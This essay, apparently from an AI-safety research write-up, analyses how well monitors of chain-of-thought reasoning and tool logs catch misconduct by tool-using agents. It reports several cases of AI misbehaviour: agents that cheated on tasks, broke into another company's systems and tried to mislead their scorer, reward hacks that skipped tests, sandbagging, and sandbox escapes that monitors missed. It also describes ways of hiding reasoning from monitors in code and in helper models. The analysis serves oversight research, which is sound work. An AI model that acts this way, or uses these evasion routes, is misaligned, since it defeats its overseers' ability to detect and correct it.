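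In these examples, most of the plan is still in the full log, but not necessarily in the chain of thought. A monitor that also read prompts, search results and tool calls would recover much of the planning. It would recover intent only where someone had to write the aim down, as with the planning program's goal.

### Long schemes and repeated planning

The best argument that planning will stay in the chain of thought is that serious schemes rarely go according to plan. A recipe from a web page can fail because a component is missing, or a stolen password can expire. The agent then has to decide what to do next, and each new decision gives it another reason to write out its reasoning. A short plan might fit in one forward pass, but a scheme lasting several days would need many.

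This could help because each change of plan is another chance for the agent to write something revealing. If an agent has to change its plan 20 times, with an independent 10% chance of writing something revealing each time, the chance of at least one revealing passage is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That figure depends heavily on the chances being independent. Qwen3-8B almost never presented a patient's sex as a reason in thousands of chains of thought. If an agent leaves out its aim that consistently, 20 changes of plan will reveal little more than one.

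Some replanning can also move into a program. An agent could write a script that checks the traffic every ten minutes and reruns the route solver after each change. The script might respond to 50 closed roads without calling the model. If its objective favours Northfuel, every new schedule will too, although the agent wrote the objective only once. This works when the agent can foresee the kinds of change that might occur. The model would probably have to handle an unforeseen kind of event, such as an employee asking why the vans always refuel in the same place.

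Agents don't always replan when they should. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents that acted step by step did worse than models that planned everything in advance. Most of their failures came from trying actions that weren't possible in the current situation, which they could have discovered by checking. Prompts that encouraged written reasoning improved some aspects of planning in three of the four models, but the gains were too small to confirm with 40 tasks. This partly supports the reply, since a careless agent is likely to fail at a scheme that needs constant adjustment. But it also means a long run may not contain much planning for a monitor to read. According to the paper, models trained for long reasoning may behave differently.

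In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents tried to cheat on a set of security tasks and broke into another company's systems, adapting their scheme over several days. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with METR, investigates the incident using about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' original chains of thought.

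The agents used tools throughout, and their reasoning revealed much about their aims. They often wrote that they were acting outside their assigned task, and some explained why they would continue anyway. An automated analysis found that 97 of 100 agents wrote about wanting access to the program that scored their work, or information about it. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and looked for ways to mislead it, but they didn't seem interested in manipulating their chains of thought. They often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people.

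METR and Redwood Research relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts, most of which were very long. These search agents made errors and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The check on whether the agents in the transcripts knew their actions were unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. A text search also can't find an aim that an agent never wrote down, so the lack of reasoning about hiding from people may mean the agents had no such aim or didn't write it down.

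The incident is good evidence that heavy tool use doesn't by itself remove intent from the text. It doesn't show that these agents had to write their aims down, because they were free to reason at length and the investigators didn't test whether the same agents could have carried out the scheme while writing less.

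## What a monitor can read in tool calls and their results

The agents in the July 2026 incident may not have needed to write much of what they wrote. A terser agent with the same tools would leave little except its tool log, so it matters how much of its work a monitor can do with the log alone. AISI defines monitorability by what an overseer can tell from an agent's "actions, outputs, and other available evidence". By that definition, moving work from the chain of thought into a tool doesn't automatically make an agent harder to monitor.

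### What the log records well

A chain of thought is the model's own account, and the model can leave things out or get them wrong. But the tool log comes from the program that runs the tools. If the log contains a request to delete a file and a result confirming the deletion, the file was deleted, whatever the model wrote about it. This holds only if the agent can't edit the log, so the developer has to store it where the agent can't access it.

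Code is also more exact than prose. "Skip customers who keep missing deliveries" could mean two missed deliveries or five, while the condition `missed >= 3` sets the threshold at three. A monitor can also run the code again to check the result.

A rerun gives the same result only if the inputs are the same. An input file may have changed since the original run, or the program may use today's date or a random number. To replay an agent's work, an overseer therefore has to keep copies of the files and record the software versions and the starting value of any random number generator. Otherwise the overseer can't tell whether a different result means that the log is wrong or just that an input has changed.

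Exact code can still be hard to read. `if int(row[7]) > 2` makes the same check as `missed >= 3` if the eighth column counts missed deliveries, but a reader who forgets that Python counts from zero will look in the seventh. A program can also download instructions from a website and run them, which leaves only an address in the log unless the overseer records everything the program loads. A monitor may have to run a long or tangled program in an isolated copy of the system to find out what it does.

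### One script with and without a purpose

Suppose the delivery agent runs this script the evening before a round:

```
import csv, json
rows = list(csv.DictReader(open("stops.csv")))
keep = []
for r in rows:
    if int(r["missed"]) >= 3:
        continue
    keep.append(r)
with open("tomorrow.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump(keep, f)
print(len(rows), len(keep))
```

It prints `14 12`. One version of the log contains nothing else. In the other, the agent first writes: "Customers who have missed three deliveries in a row have to confirm by phone, so I'm leaving them off tomorrow's list."

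| Question for the monitor | Script alone | Script with the stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| How many stops did the agent remove? | Two | Two |
| Which ones? | Those with three or more missed deliveries; a rerun gives the names | The same |
| What was the step for? | Perhaps a company rule, perhaps better on-time figures, perhaps a leftover from a test | To apply the phone rule |
| Does the code do what the agent intended? | Unclear, because there is no stated aim to compare it with | No, if `missed` counts every missed delivery instead of those in a row |
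| Was the agent allowed to do it? | Only a monitor that already knows the relevant rule can tell | The monitor can look for a phone rule |
| Is the stated purpose the real one? | There is none to check | The log doesn't settle this |

The sentence is useful even though it could be false, because the monitor can check it. If the company has no phone rule, the monitor has found a false statement that it could not have found in the script. If the rule exists, the monitor can spot an honest bug, since a customer who missed three deliveries over a whole year should still be on the list.

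A comment at the top of the script could state the script's purpose as well as the chain of thought could, and an action-only monitor would see it. But the script runs the same without a comment, so the task doesn't force the agent to write one.

### Long logs and calls with several uses

An agent may make hundreds of calls before it reports back. If a monitor checks 300 calls one at a time and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it has about a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm in an honest run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, assuming the errors are independent). Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more misconduct.

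A monitor that checks each call separately also misses misconduct spread across calls. If the agent lowers Northfuel's prices in the data file at call 12 and runs the route solver at call 240, a monitor must connect the two calls to detect the misconduct.

Some calls remain ambiguous however carefully a monitor reads them. An agent that copies the customer file to a shared folder may be making a backup, helping a colleague or leaving it for an outsider to collect. The command is identical in all three cases. Later calls may reveal the purpose, but a monitor that has to approve the copy can't wait for them.

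*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found cases like this in ControlArena, a collection of environments for testing agents that have a secret side task. Access to the chain of thought improved detection when the agent revealed the side task in its reasoning but its tool calls contained no evidence of it. The researchers still kept action-only monitoring as their main setting, because the reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful. That choice makes sense for a monitor that has to work on any vendor's agent, but it means missing those cases.

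### Three ways to test monitorability

To compare what monitors learn from actions and from reasoning, researchers need cases where they know the right verdict. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025; ICML 2026), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built 13 evaluations for this, grouped into intervention, process and outcome-property evaluations.

An intervention evaluation changes the prompt in a way that changes the model's behaviour, then tests whether a monitor can tell that the change was responsible. In the delivery case, researchers could run the agent with and without a planted sentence praising Northfuel. If the agent chooses Northfuel in 20% of runs without the sentence and 50% with it, the sentence was responsible for at least 60% of the Northfuel choices in runs that included it, by the calculation that Bürger and colleagues used for a patient's sex.

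Nobody can tell which runs make up that 60%, so Guan and colleagues give the monitor full marks for detection if it flags any 60% or more of the runs in which the agent read the sentence and chose Northfuel. They leave out cases where the change had little effect, because those are too easy. If the sentence raised the rate only from 50% to 51%, a monitor could get full marks by flagging one in 51 of those runs.

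Process evaluations use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. A model that answers correctly has presumably taken one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text. If an agent instead uses a tool to run a short loop that computes a thousand rounds of multiplication and remainders, a monitor looking for the intermediate values will find none. The program still contains the whole method, so an evaluator would have to accept it as a description of the process to avoid lowering the score unfairly.

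In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to detect something that researchers can establish from the outcome, such as whether an agent cheated. Some of these tasks ask for code so short or so fast that no honest solution should exist, so an agent whose code passes all the tests has presumably cheated, for example by tampering with the tests. In the basic version with a length limit, Guan and colleagues set the limit by dividing the length of a known solution by a number between 5 and 15. But the known solution may be far longer than necessary, so an honest agent could sometimes meet the limit. A monitor that correctly judged this agent honest would then be scored as wrong.

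Outcome-property evaluations come closest to what an overseer of tool-using agents needs, because they concern what the agent did. The other two types measure whether a monitor can recover an influence or a method, either of which may be harmless.

### The g-mean² score

A monitor can make two kinds of error, and Guan and colleagues combine them in one score:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

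The true positive rate is the share of cases with the monitored property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that flags 90% of the cheating runs and clears 80% of the honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores zero. One that flags runs at random with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. By contrast, if one run in a hundred involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything has an ordinary accuracy of 99%.

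Later work doesn't always keep the part of g-mean² that penalizes false alarms. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, divide the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags by the minimum share it ought to flag and cap the result at 1, so a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect score. Their figures are useful for comparing models under the same monitor but can't be compared with g-mean² scores. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses two variants of g-mean² to test whether further training makes models easier to monitor.

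A monitor with a high g-mean² can still raise many false alarms. One with true positive and true negative rates of 95% scores about 0.90. If it reviews 100,000 runs and 100 of them involve misconduct, it will flag 95 of those and 4,995 runs without misconduct. An overseer would have to read about 54 flagged runs for each real case.

### Actions against reasoning

The earlier result comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, March 2025). It studied a reasoning model during training on coding tasks, where the model had learned to pass tests without solving the problem. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that signals success, so the remaining tests never ran. Another was to raise an exception that told the testing software to skip them.

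A weaker model, GPT-4o, acted as the monitor. It caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs.

The action-only monitor missed 40% of the early exits and skipped tests, although they were in the code each time. The chain of thought often explained how a harmless-looking line would interact with the tests, and the monitor probably failed to work this out from the code alone. A stronger monitor, or one that could run the code and count how many tests ran, might have caught more. The 35-point gap therefore depends partly on how well GPT-4o reads code.

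Guan and colleagues made the comparison on a much wider range of tasks and models, with monitors that saw only actions and outputs, only reasoning, or both. Reasoning was substantially more informative than actions and outputs alone. They also found that a weak monitor's results improved when it was allowed to reason for longer, and improved more steeply when it could read the agent's chain of thought.

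These comparisons make tool logs look less useful than they are, because in many of the tests the "action" is only an answer. If a model picks option B because of a hint, an action-only monitor gets only the letter B. Wang and colleagues also found that monitors did far worse with actions alone, but the actions in their tests were also final answers. They left out the agent and coding tasks because the models they studied couldn't do them. A log with 200 commands and their results contains much more evidence than one letter, so the coding comparisons by Baker and colleagues are the better guide for tool-using agents.

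More recent models have narrowed the advantage of reading the reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the card, notes that action-only monitors reportedly work better for Astra than before. But they still can't easily detect behavior such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test and its wrong answers can look exactly like honest mistakes in the log.

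A monitor that sees only a model's actions can miss sandbox escapes. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped AISI's weakest simulated sandbox without alerting such a monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions, which suggests that a short series of commands can give it too little evidence to detect an escape.

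OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results together. That seems the right response to this evidence, because each part can reveal misconduct that is missing from another.

### Longer reasoning and text shortened by tools

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. They also found that a developer could replace a model on a low reasoning setting with a smaller model that thinks for longer. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would use more computation overall.

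This suggests that tools could make agents harder to monitor, because an agent with tools can do the same work with much less text. But raising a model's reasoning effort makes it write more of everything, including doubts, plans and remarks about its instructions, whereas a tool removes only particular parts of the text. If an interpreter replaces 40,000 tokens of multiplication, a monitor looking for bad intentions probably loses very little. If the shorter text also lacks the second thoughts that Bai and colleagues saw in their text-only models, the monitor may lose a good deal. Two agents that each write 500 tokens can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to monitor.

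Evidence from models that write less without tools supports the same conclusion. *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of Astra's lower monitorability in ordinary conditions to its use of fewer reasoning tokens, which gives a monitor less evidence. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, though. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even for a monitor that saw everything.

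Wang and colleagues saw something similar in a small looped model. They told it to hide its use of a suggested answer and doubled the number of times it passed information through its layers, from four to eight. Its monitorability on logic questions fell from 77.9% to 41.8%, and the number of tokens it wrote did not fully explain the drop. Monitorability changed little on several other kinds of question.

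Training may be able to put some of the missing information back. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with models that had become harder to monitor, some of them because their reasoning had been compressed, and trained them to keep as much information as possible about their output in the chain of thought. This substantially restored monitorability. For an agent with tools, the equivalent might be a short chain of thought that gives the purpose of each important call and leaves the arithmetic to the interpreter, as one sentence would have done for the van script. The difficulty of a task is not enough reason to expect an agent to write such sentences, since it can do the task without them.

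### Four kinds of tools

The usefulness of a tool log also depends on what is at the other end of the call.

| Tool | What the log shows | Where the unseen work happens | How an overseer can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter running open code | The program and whatever it prints | In the intermediate steps | Rerun it on the same inputs and print more |
| Solver with a stated objective | The goal, the conditions and the answer | In the search among options | Check the answer against the conditions, and ask for a proof or use a second solver |
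| Remote service | The request and the reply | On someone else's computers | Get the operator's records, or test the service on known cases |
| Another model | The question and the answer | In that model's activations, reasoning and own tool calls | Keep its full transcript and monitor it as a separate agent |

The unseen part is easiest to recover with **open code**. The overseer mainly needs to have saved the inputs, because the program determines everything else.

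A **solver** may examine millions of options, but an overseer often doesn't need to see them. In the loading problem, the solver chose orders B, D and E, worth €215. They pay €5.33, €5.29 and €5.63 per crate, while the rejected orders A and C pay €5.00 and €4.44. The three orders that pay most per crate fill the van exactly, so no other load can pay more. An overseer can therefore confirm the answer without repeating the search. Most problems have no such short proof, but many solvers can report a limit that no solution can beat, and an overseer can compare the answer with that limit.

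The overseer cannot tell from any of this whether €215 was the right thing to maximise, but the objective is in the log, where someone can compare it with the customer's instructions.

A **remote service** is harder to inspect. If the agent asks a traffic service for a driving time and gets "32 minutes", the log contains the request and the reply, but the maps and forecasting method belong to another company. The same request may return 41 minutes an hour later, so repeating it is a weak check on the original reply. An overseer can compare the reply with a second service or with how long the drive took. This may reveal errors, but it doesn't show how the service calculated the time. A service that stores data between calls can also act as memory outside the developer's control.

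Agents can also run their own code on remote computers. AISI describes a model taking a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an external service to try to reach the infrastructure behind the test, which set off a security alert in AISI's systems. In such cases, records at the receiving end can be as important as the agent's log, because they show what the code did after it left the agent's environment.

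**Another model** is the hardest of the four for a monitor, because it can contribute judgement and aims as well as computation. Unlike an interpreter, a helper model can decide to favour Northfuel, for example because it has read a web page with a planted recommendation. If it then sends the delivery agent a list of fuel stations, the agent's log will contain a reasonable question, a plausible list and a decision to follow it. The agent's chain of thought could be complete and truthful without containing the reason for the choice.

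If the same company runs both the main model and the helper model it calls, the company can store the helper's chain of thought and tool calls and give them to a monitor. The helper may call other models, so the company needs a way to link each transcript to the call that started it. If an outside vendor runs the helper, the company may get only an answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning.

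OpenAI has added misalignment monitoring to all "tool-using inference" in its external deployment of Astra. This covers an agent that calls a helper, but it might not cover a helper that answers without using tools, even if the helper did most of the reasoning.

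## Testing whether text is still needed when tools are available

A developer can find out whether an agent still needs its chain of thought by running the same tasks under four conditions: with neither written reasoning nor tools, with reasoning only, with tools only, and with both. Here are invented success rates for one agent:

| | No written reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | *N* = 2% | *R* = 70% |
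| Tools | *T* = 55% | *B* = 80% |

The top row is the usual necessity test, with *N* and *R* as *p*₀ and *p*₁. An *N* of 2% is slightly above the 1% limit METR used, but the agent clearly depends on its text. The bottom row is the same test with tools, so the chain of thought is necessary if *T* is close to zero and *B* is high. This agent fails that test because it succeeds more than half the time without writing any reasoning. A developer who ran only the top row would wrongly conclude that the agent can't do these tasks without written reasoning.

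Tools alone recover this share of the total gain:

(*T* − *N*) / (*B* − *N*) = (55 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 68%

Written reasoning alone recovers 68 of the same 78 points, or about 87%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because tools and written reasoning partly substitute for each other. Written reasoning adds 68 points without tools but only 25 with them, so tools replace 43 points of its contribution.

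The share is misleading when the agent fails at nearly everything. If *N*, *T* and *B* were 2%, 3% and 4%, tools would recover half the gain, but the gain would be only two points. Researchers should therefore publish all four rates, which can form quite different patterns (these are also invented):

| Pattern | Neither | Reasoning only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools replace much of the text | 2% | 70% | 55% | 80% |
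| The agent still needs text | 2% | 70% | 4% | 85% |
| The agent needs tools and text together | 2% | 3% | 4% | 75% |
| The tool does nearly everything | 2% | 3% | 95% | 96% |

In the third pattern, a tool makes the task possible, but only if the agent also writes something down, which is good news for an overseer. The van schedule fits the fourth pattern, where the agent goes from failing to succeeding without writing any text.

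### Averages, retries and monitors

Two very different agents can also have the same 55% average. One might silently solve the same 55 of 100 tasks every time and never the other 45. If reasoning lets it solve 25 of those 45, its chain of thought is necessary for those 25, and a monitor has good reason to expect text there. Another agent might solve each task in 55% of its silent attempts, so none of the tasks requires text.

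Researchers can tell these agents apart by running each task many times. Showing with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. If each attempt takes hours, that adds up to hundreds of hours of agent time.

The test should also allow as many attempts as the agent would have in use, because retries raise its chance of success. If an agent can recognise its own failures and has a 55% chance of success on each silent attempt, it has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, assuming they are independent. Under the same assumptions, a 2% chance grows to 64% over 50 attempts.

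Success rates alone don't show whether the text that tools removed was useful to a monitor. To find out, researchers could have the agent write out its reasoning both with and without tools, run the same monitor on both sets of transcripts, and compare how much misconduct it catches and how many false alarms it raises. If the monitor does equally well on both, the missing text was probably something it didn't need, such as arithmetic.

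### What existing experiments cover

METR, Dhoot and colleagues, and Bürger and colleagues tested models with and without written reasoning but gave them no tools, which covers the top row. Shen and colleagues' test of a web agent covers the bottom row. Zhou and colleagues added and removed tools while leaving the model free to reason, which covers the right-hand column. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* had three conditions, only one of them without tools. None of these experiments covers all four cells for one model on one set of tasks.

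Combining their results wouldn't fill the gap, because the models and tasks differ. Some of the tasks also couldn't go in the table, because they are impossible without tools. An agent can't book a hotel on a website without a browser, however well it reasons, so its failure without tools doesn't show whether tools replace thinking. The grid puzzle in *Can Small Agents* had the same problem, since the model needed a tool to open the file. A fair test would put the grid in the prompt under all four conditions, so that tools could help the model solve the puzzle but wouldn't be needed to read it.

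### Reasoning inside the tool call

Stopping a model from reasoning is fairly easy when it only has to answer. A September 2026 post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a prompt with the instruction "Emit the final answer as the very first token of your reply". An agent with tools can't follow that instruction because it has to write a tool call first.

A tester could begin the agent's turn with the marker that opens a tool call, leaving no room for prose before it. But the agent could still put prose inside the call, as in this repair to the van function:

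`# 41 crates must give 2 vans, so round up`  
`# adding 39 before dividing does that`  
`vans_including_part_full = (crates + 39) // 40`

The chain of thought is empty, but the agent has reasoned in its code comments. Deleting the comments afterwards wouldn't fix the test, because the agent had already read them when it wrote the last line. The tester has to stop the agent from writing them, for example by blocking the comment symbol and allowing only single-letter variable names. Even then, the agent could hide sentences in printed messages or in functions that never run. A calculator that accepts only digits and operators leaves much less room for this than an interpreter does.

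Running the tools-only condition both with and without comments would show whether the agent needs to write out its reasoning and where a monitor could find it. If the agent succeeds only with comments, it needs to write out its reasoning but can do so outside the chain of thought. A monitor would then need to read the tool log to find that reasoning.

### Calls that give the model more room to compute

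A long series of tool calls can serve as a chain of thought, as when an agent sends one multiplication at a time and reads each result before choosing the next. Tokens that contain no useful information can also improve accuracy. The Astra post tested this by adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics problem. The model's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%, although it wrote no reasoning. The effect varied, and adding just ten numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points on one set of questions about strategic scheming.

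An agent might do better with a tool simply because the returned text gives it more tokens in which to compute. Researchers can check this with a dummy tool that returns useless text of the same length. If the dummy helps as much as the real tool, the real tool's results don't explain the gain.

Evaluators should also limit the number of tool calls and report success at several limits, such as one, ten and a hundred. A monitor has very little to read when an agent succeeds with one short call, but if the agent needs a hundred, the log may show most of its method.

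### Breaking the ban and failing for other reasons

Some models reason even when told not to. The Astra post set the model's reasoning effort to low and checked the count of hidden reasoning tokens, which was zero in all 71,000 samples of the experiment with added numbers. That is reassuring for single answers, but an agent that makes 300 calls could reason on any of them, so the tester has to check every turn.

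Discarding runs in which the agent breaks the ban on written reasoning can bias the result. Suppose an agent can solve 90% of 50 easy tasks and 10% of 50 hard ones without writing out its reasoning, for a true rate of 50%. If it breaks the ban on 30 of the hard tasks and the tester discards those runs, the remaining tasks give a rate of 67%. Counting the 30 runs as failures gives 47%, which is a safer, lower estimate. It is better to block the reasoning and run the tasks again.

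A low silent success rate can also have causes other than a need for text. The model may simply be unused to the format, just as Cheng and colleagues' model invented program output when it lost its interpreter. Before concluding that text is necessary, researchers should try several prompts and, if possible, train the model to act without reasoning. The Astra post used a different prompt from the one used for earlier models because the new prompt was better at eliciting answers without reasoning.

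Models may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. This doesn't show that either model deliberately failed a test, but a model that wanted people to keep trusting its written reasoning would have a motive to do badly without it.

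凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. If their success rate stayed the same, the text they left out wasn't necessary. Researchers could add this to the four-condition test by telling the agent about a monitor in half the runs that allow reasoning.

### Tasks that tools make too easy

A tool can make a hard task trivial. If an agent can solve every problem with one line of code in an interpreter, *T* will be close to 100%, but that result is weak evidence about whether the agent could plan a theft without visible reasoning. Web search creates a similar problem when the test questions and their answers are online.

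Some tasks should be hard because they require long calculations, and others because the agent has to set up the problem, diagnose a failure or respond to something unexpected. Researchers should report the four rates separately for each kind of task. Otherwise, easy successes with a calculator could hide that the agent still needs text to recover from a failed plan.

If researchers use human completion times to measure difficulty, they should give the people the same tools as the agent. A thousand rounds of multiplication might take a person two days on paper but two minutes with Python. An agent that uses an interpreter to do this task without writing out any reasoning may have done only two minutes of thinking.

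### How much models can do without tools or text

More evidence exists for *N* than for *T*. Researchers often summarise it as a no-CoT time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time when it can't write any reasoning. Task length is measured by the time a person would need. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, December 2025) found a horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics for Claude Opus 4.5, with the horizon doubling every nine months.

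The Astra post used a broader set of 37 benchmarks from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*. They cover mathematics, puzzles, programming, security and other subjects, and most require a single-token answer. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes on these benchmarks, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. *Think Fast* gave a median forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026.

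That estimate is rough because the benchmarks were too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of them. Fitting a curve to the single-token benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. Removing the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered gave 9.2 minutes instead.

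With the imaginary benchmarks included, the fitted success rate for a task that takes a person *t* minutes, corrected for guessing, is approximately:

success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / 18.7)^0.55)

The model's success rate on silent tasks is 50% at 18.7 minutes, but it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 1.5 minutes. The model is therefore much less reliable on long silent tasks than the 18.7-minute figure might suggest.

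A commenter objected that the benchmark results did not justify assuming the imaginary failures. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some fairly short puzzles, so it would surely fail at some much longer ones. That is plausible, but the exact horizon still depends on how many failures they assume. Among the benchmarks with usable estimates, horizons also varied greatly by subject, from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for one monitoring task.

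The improvement over GPT-5.5 is easier to see in the individual scores:

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Predicting test cases | 54% | 98% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 54% | 79% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The programming results are the most relevant to tools. A model that can write a correct program without planning it in prose can also send that program to an interpreter. A model that can predict the result of a test may not need to run the test, so it may also leave less in the tool log.

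The mathematics tests in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) put Astra at about 40 minutes. A doubling every nine months from Opus 4.5's 3.5 minutes would have given only about 7 minutes by September 2026. The problems and human reference groups may differ, so the figures don't give an exact growth rate, but Astra seems well ahead of the earlier trend. Taylor and colleagues report that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

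OpenAI's November 2026 study linked silent ability to better text prediction and some architectural changes. It measured prediction by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. If a model gives two successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

Developers want lower perplexity because it generally makes models more capable, so they may increase silent reasoning without trying to. draganover found a strong correlation between perplexity and no-CoT horizons across models, and wants all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models. OpenAI calls no-CoT capability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, because propensity matters too.

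### Silent steps between calls

A time horizon measured without tools can greatly understate the length of the jobs an agent could do with tools but without visible reasoning. Suppose a planning job takes a person five hours, with four hours spent comparing routes and the rest spent on six separate ten-minute decisions. The whole job is far beyond a 20-minute time horizon without visible reasoning. But if the agent uses a solver to compare the routes, the longest piece of thinking left is ten minutes, well within that horizon.

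All six decisions still have to be right. Suppose one model gets each decision right without writing 30% of the time and a newer one does so 60% of the time. The table shows their chances of completing the job, assuming the decisions are independent:

| Silent success on each decision | One attempt at each | Up to three attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07% | 8% |
| 60% | 5% | 67% |

If the agent can recognise its mistakes and retry, doubling its success rate on each decision raises its chance of finishing the whole job from 8% to 67%.

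Commenters on the Astra post disagreed about what this means for monitoring. One argued that even four minutes of silent planning would be enough to search for ways to escape that look harmless, and that an agent could do this repeatedly throughout a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors, as long as companies were competent and the figures were accurate. The answer depends largely on whether an agent can divide a harmful project into short decisions. A four-condition test on long projects would provide better evidence than a time horizon for single answers.

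### Rating whether the text contains the reasoning

Success rates show whether an agent needs text, but not whether that text is readable and complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which Google DeepMind published in October 2025, proposes rating the text's legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who set the task could read and follow the reasoning. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer.

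The paper illustrates the ratings with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4:

| Reasoning before the answer "5" | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and shows every step | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same explanation in German to a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Shows every sum but doesn't name the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| States only that it must compute the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |

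Another language model assigns the scores. To check this rater, the researchers damaged good chains of thought, for example by encoding them or deleting important steps, and the scores fell as expected. They then rated correct answers from five reasoning models on hard questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater, every model averaged at least 97% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% for coverage.

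The rater's instructions are written for a reader with no outside tools, which makes sense when the chain of thought contains all the work. But they would give misleading results for the delivery agent. Nobody could work out the finished routes from its two sentences unaided, so coverage would be very low, even though anyone with the solver and the customer file could check the routes against the objective and limits in the tool log.

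Giving full marks to every tool call would be just as misleading, because an agent could pass the whole task to another model and copy its answer. The agent's log would then contain none of the reasoning.

A better rule would count a program's work as covered if an overseer can rerun it or check its result. Most work by interpreters and solvers would then qualify, but work by a remote service or another model would count only if the overseer had its records. The agent would still need to explain its own contribution, including why it chose the tool, how it set up the problem and how it interpreted the result.

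In the loading problem, for example, the agent adds the condition d + e ≤ 1 so that orders D and E don't travel together. The log fully covers the solver's search but not the reason for the condition. If the agent also writes that D is bleach and E is flour, a reader can follow the whole decision without seeing the 32 possible loads.

Raters could score the coverage of the chain of thought alone and of the chain of thought and tool log together. A large difference between the scores would show that a monitor needs the log. If both scores were low, important reasoning would be missing from the chain of thought and the log.

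Under the DeepMind paper's rule for guesses, a model gets full coverage on a multiple-choice question if it states that it guessed, because that accurately describes what it did. A model could abuse this rule by working out the answer silently and claiming to have guessed. An agent that writes "the solver chose these routes" makes a similar statement, but an overseer can check it against the tool log.

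The score also depends on the rater's ability. The DeepMind team warns that this ability determines which steps the model must write out. As raters improve, they may treat large leaps in the reasoning as obvious even though a person couldn't follow them. Comparing scores across years would require using the same rater or having people check the ratings regularly.

The DeepMind method is meant for tasks where the model needs its chain of thought. When the agent has tools, researchers would have to choose those tasks again, keeping only the ones where *T* is close to zero and *B* is high. On the other tasks, low coverage might just mean that the agent had little to work out for itself.

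## What safety cases can still claim for agents with tools

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, which Julian Schulz published in October 2025, describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

- **Inability:** the system can't cause one in any plausible deployment.
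- **Control:** the safeguards around the system would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one, but the evidence shows that it won't choose to.
- **Deference:** an AI system that people already trust judges it to be safe.

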